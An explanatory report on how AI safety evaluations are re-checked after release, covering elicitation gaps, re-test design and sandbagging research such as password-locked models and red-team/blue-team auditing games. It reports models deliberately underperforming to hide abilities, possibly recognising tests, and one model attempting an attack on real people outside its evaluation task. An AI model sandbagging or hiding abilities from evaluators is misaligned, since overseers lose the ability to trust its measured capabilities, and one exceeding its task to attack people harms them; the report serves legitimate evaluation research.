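# Re-evaluating AI systems after release: do earlier safety evaluations hold up?

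## What does it mean to re-evaluate an AI system after release?

AI developers usually test a new model for danger before they release it. These tests, called safety evaluations, examine whether an AI system can do something harmful, whether it tends to, or whether the protections around it hold. Testers might ask a model to break into a simulated company network, or ask it questions that someone making a chemical weapon would need answered. Developers, government institutes and independent organisations all run these evaluations. The results help a company decide whether to release a model and how tightly to guard it afterwards.

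A re-evaluation is any later check of an earlier evaluation's conclusion. Released models stay in use while testing methods improve, and users try things that the first testers never thought of. The later check may confirm the first result, reveal an ability or a weakness that the first testers missed, or show that they overstated the model's danger.

### The model and the system around it

A model is a set of weights, often many billions of numbers, which a developer sets through training and which determine how the software turns an input into an output. Most people use a deployed system rather than handling the weights themselves. The system consists of the model, its safeguards, its tools (such as a web browser or a command line) and the rules on who may use it. A safeguard is a measure that keeps people from misusing a capable model, such as training it to refuse certain requests or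 filtering what users send it.

The rules about who can use an AI system are part of that system, just as its filters are. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The same model on a website open to anyone would be a different system with a different risk.

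Many systems also include a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps so that it works as an agent. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) points out that published scores mix what the model can do with what the scaffold lets it do. If one team tests model A with its best scaffold and another tests model B with its own, nobody can tell how much of the difference in scores comes from the models.

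Safety evaluations cover capability, safeguards and behaviour. Capability is what a model can do when someone gets it to try. Safeguard tests measure whether the protections stop a person who wants harmful help. Behaviour is what the system tends to do of its own accord, for instance whether it stays within its assigned task or deceives its user. A model can be highly capable and behave well, yet still help a criminal who words the request cleverly. Behaviour also depends on more than the weights. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) argues this point and proposes experiments that hold the model fixed and change only the way people interact with it.

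### Elicitation, and why a failed task proves little

A model seldom shows its full ability on the first try. Elicitation means using prompts, tools, computing budget or further training to bring out what it can do, and the effect can be very large. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites an example from cybersecurity. On the benchmark CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, which are memory errors that an attacker can sometimes use to take over a program. When Project Naptime gave the same model a new scaffold, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it had several.

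A little notation helps here. Let S be the score that a test measured. Let C be the true capability, meaning the score that the same model would reach on the same tasks under the strongest elicitation that matters for the risk. Where the worry is misuse, that is roughly what a motivated attacker could bring to bear, which is also the standard in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind. As long as the grading is sound,

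S ≤ C,

because a model that solved a task was able to solve it, while a model that failed might have succeeded with a better prompt or more time. The elicitation gap is the difference between what an evaluation measured and what the same model achieves with stronger elicitation. At its full size it equals C − S. Nobody observes C directly, though, so any gap that researchers report is itself a minimum.

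Release decisions depend on a capability threshold, T, a level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger protection. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for each kind of danger it tracks. In cybersecurity, a model reaches "High" if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. (These definitions come from version 2. OpenAI was preparing another version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).) In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level. OpenAI had earlier judged only that Astra might reach that level, and changed its assessment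 after running more evaluations.

If the score S reaches the threshold T, the model has crossed the threshold, and only a fault in the test could overturn that finding. If S falls short of T, the true capability C may be above or below T. For example, if T is 60% and S is 45%, C could be 50% or 80%. A developer who releases the model because of that score is also assuming that the gap C − S is smaller than T − S, which here is 15 points. For GPT-4 Turbo and the buffer overflows, the gap C − S on a single attempt was at least 66 points.

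Evaluators try to cover this assumption with a safety margin, m. They treat the threshold as reached once S + m ≥ T, so with a margin of 20 points they would hold back the model in the example (45 + 20 = 65). They can then infer from a low score that a model is safe, provided the true gap is no larger than m. But m is hard to choose. METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous autonomous abilities, has measured how much extra elicitation raised the scores of earlier models, and uses the results to make what it calls "very approximate estimates" of how a model would score after more work. A margin based on past models may be too small for the next one. There is also no obvious point at which to stop eliciting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* concedes that there will always be some way to improve a model's performance, and leaves open how much effort is appropriate.

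OpenAI accepts this logic in its framework, which describes any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", and it promises to watch for new techniques and reassess. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that a lower bound is not enough, since the reason for testing is to put an upper limit on what the model can do. The objection is logically right, and a promise to reassess later does not provide that limit on the day of release. Barnett and Thiergart's analysis, though otherwise sceptical, offers a partial answer. To rule out misuse, evaluators only need to be better than attackers at drawing out a model's abilities, rather than find everything it could ever do. They can have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without refusal training. But Barnett and Thiergart think current evaluations very likely fall short of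 this, and the advantage largely disappears if someone steals or publishes the weights. Being better than attackers also gives no protection against a model that acts on its own and uses abilities that no human managed to draw out.

All of this depends on sound grading, and grading errors can favour the model. METR's guidelines let testers correct for "spurious" failures, such as those that better tooling would easily fix, but METR warns that testers who wrongly class a real failure as spurious will overestimate the model. A test's set-up can also make a model look more capable than it is. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of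 its completed runs, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. But a misconfigured router had let the models reach internal services without first breaking in from outside, so the result is good evidence of what they can do inside such a network but much weaker evidence that they can get in. The same evaluation may also have understated the models' abilities in other respects, since AISI noted that a better scaffold or a bigger budget could have improved the results, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports.

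Tests of safeguards and behaviour can likewise reveal a problem but not rule one out. If testers find no prompt that defeats a filter, a more inventive attacker still might. Barnett and Thiergart make a parallel argument about "honeypots", situations in which a model could do harm and seemingly get away with it. A model that does no harm in a honeypot may have recognised the test. It might even underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

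### Testing with safeguards off and with safeguards on

Refusals make capability harder to measure, because a model that declines to answer a question about nerve agents scores zero on it whether or not it knows the answer. The refusal lowers S but doesn't change C. OpenAI therefore runs its capability tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, with the best scaffolds available, and plans separate reports on capabilities and safeguards.

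Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that developers should publish safety results for every model both with and without its safeguards. With safeguards off, testers estimate what an attacker could do after bypassing the protections through a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the refusal training), further training, or theft of the weights. With safeguards on, they estimate what an ordinary customer with bad intentions could get from the model. Both results matter when deciding how to release a model. A model with dangerous abilities that reliably refuses may be fit for a controlled online service, but its developer should not release the weights. A model that complies with everything but can do nothing dangerous may be safe to release for now, though the same weak refusals could be dangerous in a more capable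 successor.

In a small demonstration, *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen et al., 2025) tested two OpenAI models, o1 and GPT-4o, on chemistry questions harmless enough that the models did not refuse them. Both answered 70–75% correctly. The researchers then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. GPT-4o complied with half of them, and o1 with fewer than 15%. A reader who saw only the capability scores would miss this difference. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards and describe their risk cut-offs as arbitrary, so the results illustrate the method but do not rate the models.

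*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which tested openly available models with their safeguards in place and with them removed, multiplies a model's willingness to answer dangerous questions by its accuracy on harmless stand-in questions. The product is a useful summary, though the toolkit's documentation describes it as only a proxy, and two models with the same score can differ widely once their safeguards are removed. A model with 70% accuracy that answers one dangerous request in ten scores 0.07, as does a model with 7% accuracy that answers them all. If removing the safeguards makes the first model answer every request, its score rises to 0.70, while the second model's score stays at 0.07.

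The evaluation results used to justify release have changed as models have improved. In January 2025, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* described the usual case for release as an argument from incompetence, in which a model that cannot do dangerous things must be safe. That argument no longer works once a model crosses a capability threshold, and the case for release then rests on safeguards and behaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) accordingly describes safety reviews that cover both models and safeguards at each stage, from training to public release. Readers of a single headline figure still need to know whether it measures what the model can do or how it behaves with safeguards in place. For example, AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for its Zero Energy tests, and warns that the results do not reflect what the models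 do in public deployment.

### Four ways to check an earlier result

People re-evaluate AI systems in four main ways, and each leaves something out.

| Kind | What the checkers do | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-test | Run the model again on the same or comparable tasks, with different tools, budgets or attacks | That the model can do more, or its safeguards stop less, than the first test found | The model's limit, since a stronger test might find more |
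| Re-scoring | Compute a new result from old runs after changing the grading, the task set or the statistics | That the first figure was too low or too high | What the model would have done with better elicitation |
| Record review | Search the stored transcripts of past runs for events that testers missed | That a particular event took place | How the model acts in situations that nobody ran |
| Comparison with real use | Set the test results beside what happens among actual users | Whether the test predicted practice | Misuse that nobody has detected or yet attempted |

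A re-test can investigate why a model behaved as it did, not only what it can do. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cyber evaluations, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people outside the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues rebuilt the evaluation in simulation and ran the model again to study why it had acted that way (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

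Four things may have changed between the earlier evaluation and the later one: the model version, the system around it, the strength of the test, and the tools available to outsiders. Developers often update a model under a familiar name, but a result for GPT-6.2 Astra is not a re-test of GPT-6 Astra. The system can also change while the weights stay the same. OpenAI's framework calls for new testing when a change, such as letting customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data) or publishing its weights, means the old reports no longer reasonably apply. A stronger test raises S without changing C. Better tools for outsiders raise C, because C depends on what an attacker can use, so a first evaluation that was correct at the time can become outdated. To find out which change produced a new result, checkers have to hold the others constant, which is the main difficulty in designing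 a fair re-test.

An evaluation overstated a system's safety if people drew stronger assurance from it than the test supported, even if the score was accurate. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report on AI capabilities, observes that a claim about what a model can do is really a claim about a testing configuration if it doesn't explain how the testers elicited the capability. For example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflows in the original test set-up. That result remained true after Project Naptime reached 71%, but it had never established that GPT-4 Turbo could not exploit buffer overflows.

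## How can an earlier evaluation be re-tested fairly?

Suppose a developer reported that its model solved 10% of a set of hacking tasks, and another team now reports 60%. To find out what caused the difference, the second team has to establish what the developer claimed, get the same model and reproduce the old result. Then it can change one thing at a time, following rules it wrote down before seeing any new scores.

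### Recovering the original result

Re-testers first decide which claim to check. Often they check the assumption behind the release decision, that the safety margin m covers whatever the first test missed. Suppose the model scored 10% on the first test, m is 15 points and the threshold T is 40%. The evaluators then assumed that the model could reach at most 25%. If a re-test gets the old model to 30%, the margin was too small, but the model has not yet been shown to cross the threshold.

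METR's (2024) elicitation guidelines ask evaluators to finish by declaring in writing that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, that another team would be unlikely to do much better, and that their safety margin is sufficient. METR suggests checking these declarations later by having another team try to raise the score and by comparing the projected performance with what agents go on to achieve. This gives a re-test a clear target, since the first evaluators have already said what result would prove them wrong.

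The re-testers then need the same model, which the name on a website does not guarantee. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a body of nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators to record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the test code and every setting. The provider matters because the same model weights can have materially different capabilities when different companies host them. One company may allow the model less text at a time, or store the weights at lower numerical precision to save computing power. An average score seldom reveals such problems, so the guide tells evaluators to try a few tasks first, compare the results with published scores, and investigate any large discrepancy.

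Reproducing the old result serves the same purpose. If the old agent now scores 22% with what is supposedly the same model, then 12 points of any later rise did not come from the new agent. Re-testers can't expect an exact match, though, because a model's outputs vary between runs even at "temperature zero", the setting meant to remove randomness. This is partly due to how the provider batches requests together. Re-testers therefore have to judge a discrepancy against the spread of scores over several runs.

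### Separating a better model from a better agent

The UK AI Security Institute's reasons for re-testing a system after release include model updates and new agent frameworks. If both occur between two tests, a two-by-two design can separate their effects. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% | 30% |
| New model | 25% | 60% |

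A headline would compare 10% with 60% and report a rise of 50 points. But the new agent raised the old model's score by only 20 points, from 10% to 30%, and this is the part that the first evaluation missed through under-elicitation. With the old agent, the new model scored 15 points more than the old one. If these two gains simply added up, the new model with the new agent would score 10 + 20 + 15 = 45%. It scored 60%, so the last 15 points come from the two changes in combination:

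60 − 30 − 25 + 10 = 15.

This could happen if, for example, the new agent offers tools that only the new model can use well.

Only 20 points of the 50-point rise count against the first evaluation. The rest came from the new model. Whether the 20 points matter depends on the threshold. If it was 25%, the old model could already cross it, and the first evaluators were wrong to conclude that it could not. If it was 50%, their conclusion still holds, at least with this agent.

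The same table shows how a missing cell can lead to a wrong estimate. Suppose the developer has withdrawn the old model, so nobody can run it with the new agent. The re-testers still know that the new agent adds 35 points to the new model's score. If they assume it would have added as much to the old model's score, they will estimate the old model's ability at 45%, when the true figure in this example is 30%.

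The 15 points for the combination are also less reliable than they look, because they depend on measuring gains in percentage points. The new agent raised the old model's odds of success from 1:9 to 3:7, a factor of about 3.9, and the new model's from 1:3 to 3:2, a factor of 4.5. Measured in odds, then, the agent helped both models almost equally. The 20 points come from running the old model with the new agent, so they don't depend on any assumption about how gains add up.

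Chance can also produce differences between the cells. If each cell uses 100 tasks with one run per task, and the four cells are independent, the 95% interval around the 20-point gain is roughly ±11 points, so the gain is probably real. The interval around the combined effect is about ±17 points, wide enough to include zero. Using the same 100 tasks in every cell usually narrows both intervals, because differences in task difficulty partly cancel out. NIST, the US standards institute, analysed results from 22 AI models on three benchmarks with generalised linear mixed models, a family of regressions that can allow for some questions being harder than others. It found that this method often gave more precise estimates of uncertainty than current techniques.

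Each added factor doubles the number of cells, so also varying the token budget and the safeguards would require 16 cells. A team that only wants to know whether the first evaluation underestimated the old model needs just the top row.

"The same agent" can also mean either that both models get identical prompts or that testers spend equal effort tuning the prompts to each model. A prompt written for the old model may suit the new one badly, and the score would then be a poor measure of what the new model can do. The International Network's guide accepts either approach, depending on the question, but requires the same grading throughout. If the old grader was faulty, re-testers can run the corrected one on both the new outputs and the old ones, provided the old ones were saved.

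### Developing the method on one set of tasks and measuring on another

Testers trying to improve a score will try many prompts and keep the best, which inflates the result even when no prompt is better than another. Suppose a model's true success rate is 10% with every prompt. Its score on 100 tasks will vary by about 3 points from run to run by chance. If testers try 20 prompts and the chance variation in each run is independent, the best score will average about 15 or 16%. This looks like an elicitation gap of 5 points or more, but the same prompt would score about 10% on new tasks.

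Under METR's guidelines, testers use a development suite to experiment on and a separate test suite for the final score. On the development suite, they give the model the best tools they have, including at least a command line, room to reason step by step and a way to manage long tasks. They then study why the model fails and treat each failure according to its cause.

Even on the test suite, testers may correct spurious failures, which are those with an easy fix that would work on almost any task. If the agent's code cut off part of the instructions, for example, they can repair the fault and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. Other failures have no obvious remedy, such as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. Testers try to overcome these on the development suite with training or better tools, but any that remain on the test suite count as failures.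 METR also recognises trade-offs, where a fix for one task could hurt performance on another. For example, an agent that checks every step may avoid mistakes but run out of budget. Testers can either correct each of these cases as if it were spurious, or look for a general fix during development and accept the failures that remain.

Under the guidelines, testers can stop tuning the agent only once they have dealt with all the spurious failures on the development suite. They must also have addressed every major type of failure, or have addressed the five most important types and found new ones emerging. A much higher score on the development suite than on the test suite suggests overfitting, meaning that the testers adapted the agent to the tasks they practised on. METR then recommends trying a less closely fitted agent, in case the tuning has lowered the test score.

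Allowing corrections during a test leaves room for judgement, so METR wants a third party to read the transcripts and confirm that every failure was scored correctly. It adds that researchers' discretion over which runs to exclude or repeat should never lower the total score. Both rules suit a developer testing its own model, who has a motive to report a low score. Someone re-testing the model may have the opposite motive, since a critic gains more attention from a high score. A reviewer of a re-test should therefore check the successes just as closely as the failures, especially any successes that the testers awarded after a correction.

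METR had not carried out a full evaluation by this method when it published the guidelines, and it described them as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". Separating development from measurement has a firmer basis than the particular list of failures, and the International Network's guide makes the separation stricter. Evaluators look closely at two to five tasks to get a sense of how the model behaves, tune their method on 70–80% of the tasks, and keep the remaining 20–30% for the final measurement, without looking at them while tuning. The guide calls failing to keep the data apart "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation.

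Separating development tasks from measurement tasks makes the score less precise. If re-testers reserve 25 of a benchmark's 100 tasks for measurement, a score of 30% on those 25 has a 95% interval of about ±18 points. According to the guide, its percentages are a rule of thumb, and the absolute number of tasks usually matters more. Re-testers can instead write new tasks of the same kind for development and keep the whole original set for measurement, so that the new score is directly comparable with the old one.

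### Agreeing the rules before the first run

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute elicited models' capabilities in inconsistent ways, and what worked on one model or task often failed on the next. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes how the institute's Science of Evaluations team spent two months standardising the practice. Researchers now work from a checklist. They set a baseline, decide on the type of analysis, run a pilot study and make sure that no test data leaks into development. They also report techniques that failed, which helps anyone who re-tests the model later see what the first team tried. The institute calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and leaves the more creative parts, such as writing prompts, to evolving norms.

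The institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. It also notes that malicious users differ in skill, expertise and computing power. Re-testers should therefore say whose abilities their elicitation is meant to match. If the first evaluation concluded that a novice could not build a working attack with the model's help, a success by ten specialists with a large budget does not contradict that conclusion.

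The International Network's guide describes preregistration, in which evaluators write down their experiments, draft the reports of results, and have both approved before they start work on the model. For a re-test, the plan would fix the grading rules, the number of runs, the token budget and the point at which elicitation stops. Without a stopping rule, testers can carry on until they get the dramatic result they hope for, or stop early to preserve a reassuring one. Evaluators can still make changes, such as rewriting a prompt that the model misunderstands, but under the guide, they document what they changed, why, and what difference it made.

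Such practices are still new. The guide builds on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced a draft for public comment in January 2026 and acknowledged that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". The International Network also wrote mainly for automatically graded questions and left agents to other guidance, although many of its rules also apply to them.

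### Planting a capability to see whether testers can find it

A tester who raises a score from 10% to 30% cannot tell whether 30% is close to the model's limit, because nobody knows that limit for an ordinary model. Researchers get around this by building a model whose limit they know. They hide an ability in the model, then check how much of it an elicitation method recovers.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. For programming, the trained model had about seven billion parameters and the weaker one had a billion. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. The score with the password gave them a ceiling to compare their results against, which an ordinary evaluation lacks.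 Their main tasks were programming, mathematics, explaining errors in code, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

Fine-tuning on good examples worked well. On tasks that require long answers, one worked example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 examples did little better than four. MMLU needed a few hundred, perhaps because its answers are single letters, which give the model much less to learn from than a complete solution. Training on one kind of problem often unlocked others, even when the researchers had locked them with different passwords. But fine-tuning never brought the models' code explanations back to the level they reached with the password.

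Results were worse when the examples were poor. Locked models trained on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, did better than Llama 7B itself but often remained far below their ceiling. In 2024, Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on examples from an earlier version of Claude. Greenblatt and colleagues concluded that their result weakens the conclusions anyone can draw from such a test.

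The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no examples, only a way to recognise correct answers. In each round of one version, the model produced 640 answers and the researchers trained it on the best 64. This recovered most of the programming ability. The approach did worse on mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a model so weak at mathematics that there was hardly ever a correct answer to reward. The same difficulty could arise with a dangerous task that no human can demonstrate and that the model almost never completes by itself.

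A test on a password-locked model only works if the elicitation method never uses the password. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes a method that compares a model's internal activity when it answers honestly with its activity when it underperforms. The obvious way to get honest answers from a locked model is to supply the password, but an evaluator who had the password wouldn't need elicitation. The researchers instead wrote the start of the model's reply, which recovers part of the hidden ability, and used the resulting answers as a stand-in for honest ones. They also tested the method on a model built to be harder to unlock, whose internal representations as well as its answers change when the password is missing.

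### When the model may be underperforming on purpose

Repeated runs average out bad luck, but they may not correct for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. The model may get the same low score every time, and the narrow confidence interval around that score will look reassuring.

*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) checks whether language models are deliberately underperforming by using a test that psychologists give to people suspected of faking memory loss. On 100 questions with four options each, someone who knows nothing should get about 25 right by guessing. A score of 12 is three standard deviations below that, which is very unlikely unless the person recognises the correct answers and avoids them. But the small models in the study, when told to underperform, tended to favour a particular answer position rather than avoid the right answer. A score well below chance is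 therefore strong evidence of hidden knowledge, but a score at or above chance does not rule it out.

A model that deliberately underperforms, or sandbags, can do so more cleverly by making the mistakes that a weaker model would make. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether evaluators could detect this. At the UK AI Security Institute and two other organisations, a red team prepared five models, of which two underperformed unless they received a password and three were benign. A blue team had to identify the underperformers. To cause false alarms, the red team gave some of the models odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

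In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activations, but could not train the models. It classified only one of the five models correctly and flagged all three benign ones as sandbagging. It was confident that only Cedar was fit for deployment, but Cedar was a sandbagger. Cedar had learned to imitate the outputs of a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, so its mistakes looked genuine. Prompting was particularly misleading because even irrelevant prompts, including Bible verses, sometimes improved the benign models' scores, and the blue team never found a principled way to tell suspicious improvements from innocent ones. Probes, which are statistical detectors of deception, did flag Cedar, but double negatives set them off in other models, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

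In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could also fine-tune the models. Training on a single correct example from the test raised Cedar's scores sharply, and the team identified it as a sandbagger. But the team classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because it ran out of time to train Oak, a second sandbagger, on hacking tasks, the only ones where Oak underperformed. When Taylor and colleagues did this afterwards, Oak's score rose by about 35 points. Training Oak on other kinds of task did not help. Training the models to stop refusing requests did not help either, although earlier studies, including *The Elicitation Game* (2025) by Hofstätter and colleagues, had recovered hidden abilities that way. Taylor and colleagues note that such studies often used training data much closer to the test.

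Training raised Oak's score by 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13, so the training had improved the model beyond the ability that the red team had hidden. On noughts and crosses, one example took most models to almost 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by repeating the moves it had seen. Benign models also gained, in one case by 10 points on a set of hard science questions. A rise in score after fine-tuning may therefore combine an ability that the model was hiding, one that the first testers failed to bring out, and one that it has just learned.

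That mixture may not matter much for assessing risk. An attacker who can fine-tune a model benefits from all of it, and Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train on the test task to remove any sandbagging, without first proving that it exists. The mixture matters a great deal for judging the first evaluation, because a re-tester who reports a 35-point elicitation gap for Oak would be accusing the first testers of missing something that, for the most part, prompting could not have revealed. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out without supplying it. Asking the model to translate like a professional is reasonable by this standard, but including a French–English dictionary in the prompt is not. Fine-tuning needs a similar limit. Testers can look for it by giving the same training to a model they know has no hidden abilities,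 though this control is imperfect because models differ in how much they gain.

Planted capabilities may also be easier to recover than natural ones. A password-locked model follows a simple rule trained into it, whereas a real model might underperform for reasons that depend on context in complicated ways. Greenblatt and colleagues had also trained their models to be good at the hidden task, which may have made the ability easier to recover. In a small experiment, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as those locked afterwards. A model with goals of its own might also perform well whenever it recognised that it was being trained, then go back to underperforming elsewhere.

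Taylor and colleagues note that real sandbagging could be easier to catch than the kind they tested. Their models underperformed automatically, while a real sandbagger might have to reason about when and how to underperform, and leave traces of this in its written reasoning. The final game had only one blue team and two sandbagging models, both built on the same Llama model, so it can't show how often detection would succeed in general. If an elicitation method fails to recover a planted ability, that is strong evidence against the method, but success is weaker evidence in its favour because the real case may be harder.

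### Access, leaked tasks and cost

Many outside re-testers are in the same position as the blue team in its first phase, or a worse one. They can send prompts and read the replies, but if the developer keeps the model's weights private, they can't fine-tune it or examine its activations. They often can't test a version without safeguards either. If the developer tested such a version and outsiders re-test the public product, the second score may be lower only because of refusals. Developers have reason to be cautious, since deeper access could expose trade secrets or make the model easier to tamper with. They could still have their own staff run test tasks and training examples sent by outsiders, but the outsiders would have to trust the developer to follow their instructions.

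Once a developer has withdrawn a model or replaced it under the same name, re-testing may be impossible. Outsiders can keep copies of open-weight models, but for other models they have only the old records. The International Network's guide tells evaluators to keep full logs, including the model's inputs and outputs and the grader's judgments. With these, a later team can at least correct the grading or search for events that the first team missed.

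Leaked tasks also distort a re-test. If the first evaluators published their tasks, a newer model may have seen the solutions during training, while the old one could not have. In the two-by-two table, this would make the new model look more capable than it is. Even with the old model, the new agent can benefit if it has a web browser and finds the answers online. METR looks for signs of memorisation, such as long verbatim quotations from existing solutions or a finished program written straight out on a task that normally takes trial and error. It wants testers to have such specific evidence before they exclude a high score, since otherwise they could dismiss any inconvenient success as memorised.

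Secret tasks reduce the risk that a model has already seen the test. NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they cannot have seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, though it will begin with models that handle images as well as text. However, an independent team cannot repeat a test it is not allowed to see. As a compromise, the original evaluators could hold back some comparable tasks and release them only to re-testers.

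All of this takes time. METR hoped that a small team, once set up and experienced, could complete its elicitation procedure within a month, but warned that finding and fixing failures at test time could take a lot of labour. Tuning an agent separately for an old model and a new one could nearly double the work. The International Network leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice, and which steps a team with little money should prioritise.

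## How much more capable do models look with better tools and training?

Testers can raise a model's score by improving its scaffold or training it further. Re-tests since 2024 have found gains from almost nothing to 95 percentage points. Much of that variation comes from how severely the first test limited the model.

### How tools, reasoning and training raise a score

Meta's CyberSecEval 2, the benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited so few buffer overflows, gave models very little help. In its software exploitation tests, the model received the source code of a C++ program and had to reply with only an input that would exploit or crash it. The model could not reason in writing or run the program. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought this made the tasks unrealistically difficult, because human researchers work by guessing, testing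 and revising. Their scaffold, Naptime, lets a model do the same.

With Naptime, the model can write out its reasoning before it acts. A language model generates text one piece at a time and can refer back to what it has already written, so it can keep intermediate results in its written reasoning. Naptime also includes a Python interpreter for exact calculations, such as converting a number into its 32-bit binary form. A debugger lets the model pause the program and inspect its memory. If an input is a few bytes too short, the model can discover and correct the error, whereas under Meta's rules its first answer was final. The software then checks automatically whether the solution works.

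The ability to correct mistakes matters most on long tasks. Suppose a task takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time. If a single mistake ruins the attempt, the model will succeed about 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). If its tools let it catch and fix half its mistakes, each step works 95% of the time and the whole task about 60%, even though the model itself hasn't changed. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* compared three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks such as web research and reading files. On the harder tasks, the scaffolds with a separate planning stage made fewer tool calls than a simple loop but recovered from errors more often.

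Further training can make the model better at using tools or stop it from refusing. But it may also teach the model something new, as the auditing games for sandbagging showed.

### Three early re-tests

In March 2024, METR measured how much GPT-4 improved through OpenAI's training and then through METR's tools. Glazunov and Brand published their CyberSecEval 2 results that June. In December, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues re-tested InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 hacking puzzles at high-school level, in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*. Some of the headline figures compare different models, so the last column of the table below shows what changed when the model stayed the same.

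| Test | Earlier models | Later models | Headline rise | Rise with the same model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval 2, buffer overflows | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.05 to 1.00 | 0.05 to 1.00 |
| CyberSecEval 2, advanced memory corruption | Top scorer in Meta's paper (GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.16) | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.24 to 0.76 | 0.32 to 0.55, after corrections and with equal attempts |
| InterCode-CTF | Gemini 1.0 (29%), GPT-4 (40%), the EnIGMA agent (72%) | GPT-4o, with o1-preview for planning | 29% or 72% to 95% | GPT-4o: 26 to 79 of 85 tasks |
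| METR's 195 agent tasks | GPT-4 before instruction training | GPT-4, June 2023 version | 5% to 38% | 25 points from OpenAI's training, 8 from METR's tools |

The buffer overflow result is the clearest case of poor elicitation. Glazunov and Brand first ran GPT-4 Turbo with Meta's original prompt and got 0.02, close to Meta's 0.05. Twenty attempts per task raised the score to 0.20, but only through partial solutions, and they expected it to level off at around 0.50 with more attempts. With Naptime, ten attempts gave a perfect score. None of the rise came from a newer model, and extra attempts alone explain little of it.

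Naptime barely helped the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 0.19 with Meta's prompt and 0.21 with Naptime when it had twenty attempts. Part of the problem may have been that the prompt never mentioned that the model had to exploit a vulnerability. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence saying so, Gemini 1.5 Flash, another small model, rose from 0.26 to 0.72.

The 52-point headline rise in advanced memory corruption overstates what the tools achieved. It is measured from the old top score of 0.24, which another model achieved, while GPT-4 Turbo had scored 0.16. Glazunov and Brand also added software that detects crashes more reliably, and this alone doubled GPT-4 Turbo's score to 0.32 on a single attempt, without giving the model any extra help. They then found that many of the tasks had an unintended easy solution. With this removed, and with the better crash detection and twenty attempts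 in both cases, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.32 with Meta's prompt and 0.55 with Naptime. Reasoning and tools therefore account for about 23 points, less than half of the rise.

Meta had concluded that current models were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence. Glazunov and Brand showed that the scores behind that conclusion were too low, but they didn't claim that the models were ready for serious work. Every task in the benchmark contains a bug, whereas much of real security research is working out where to look.

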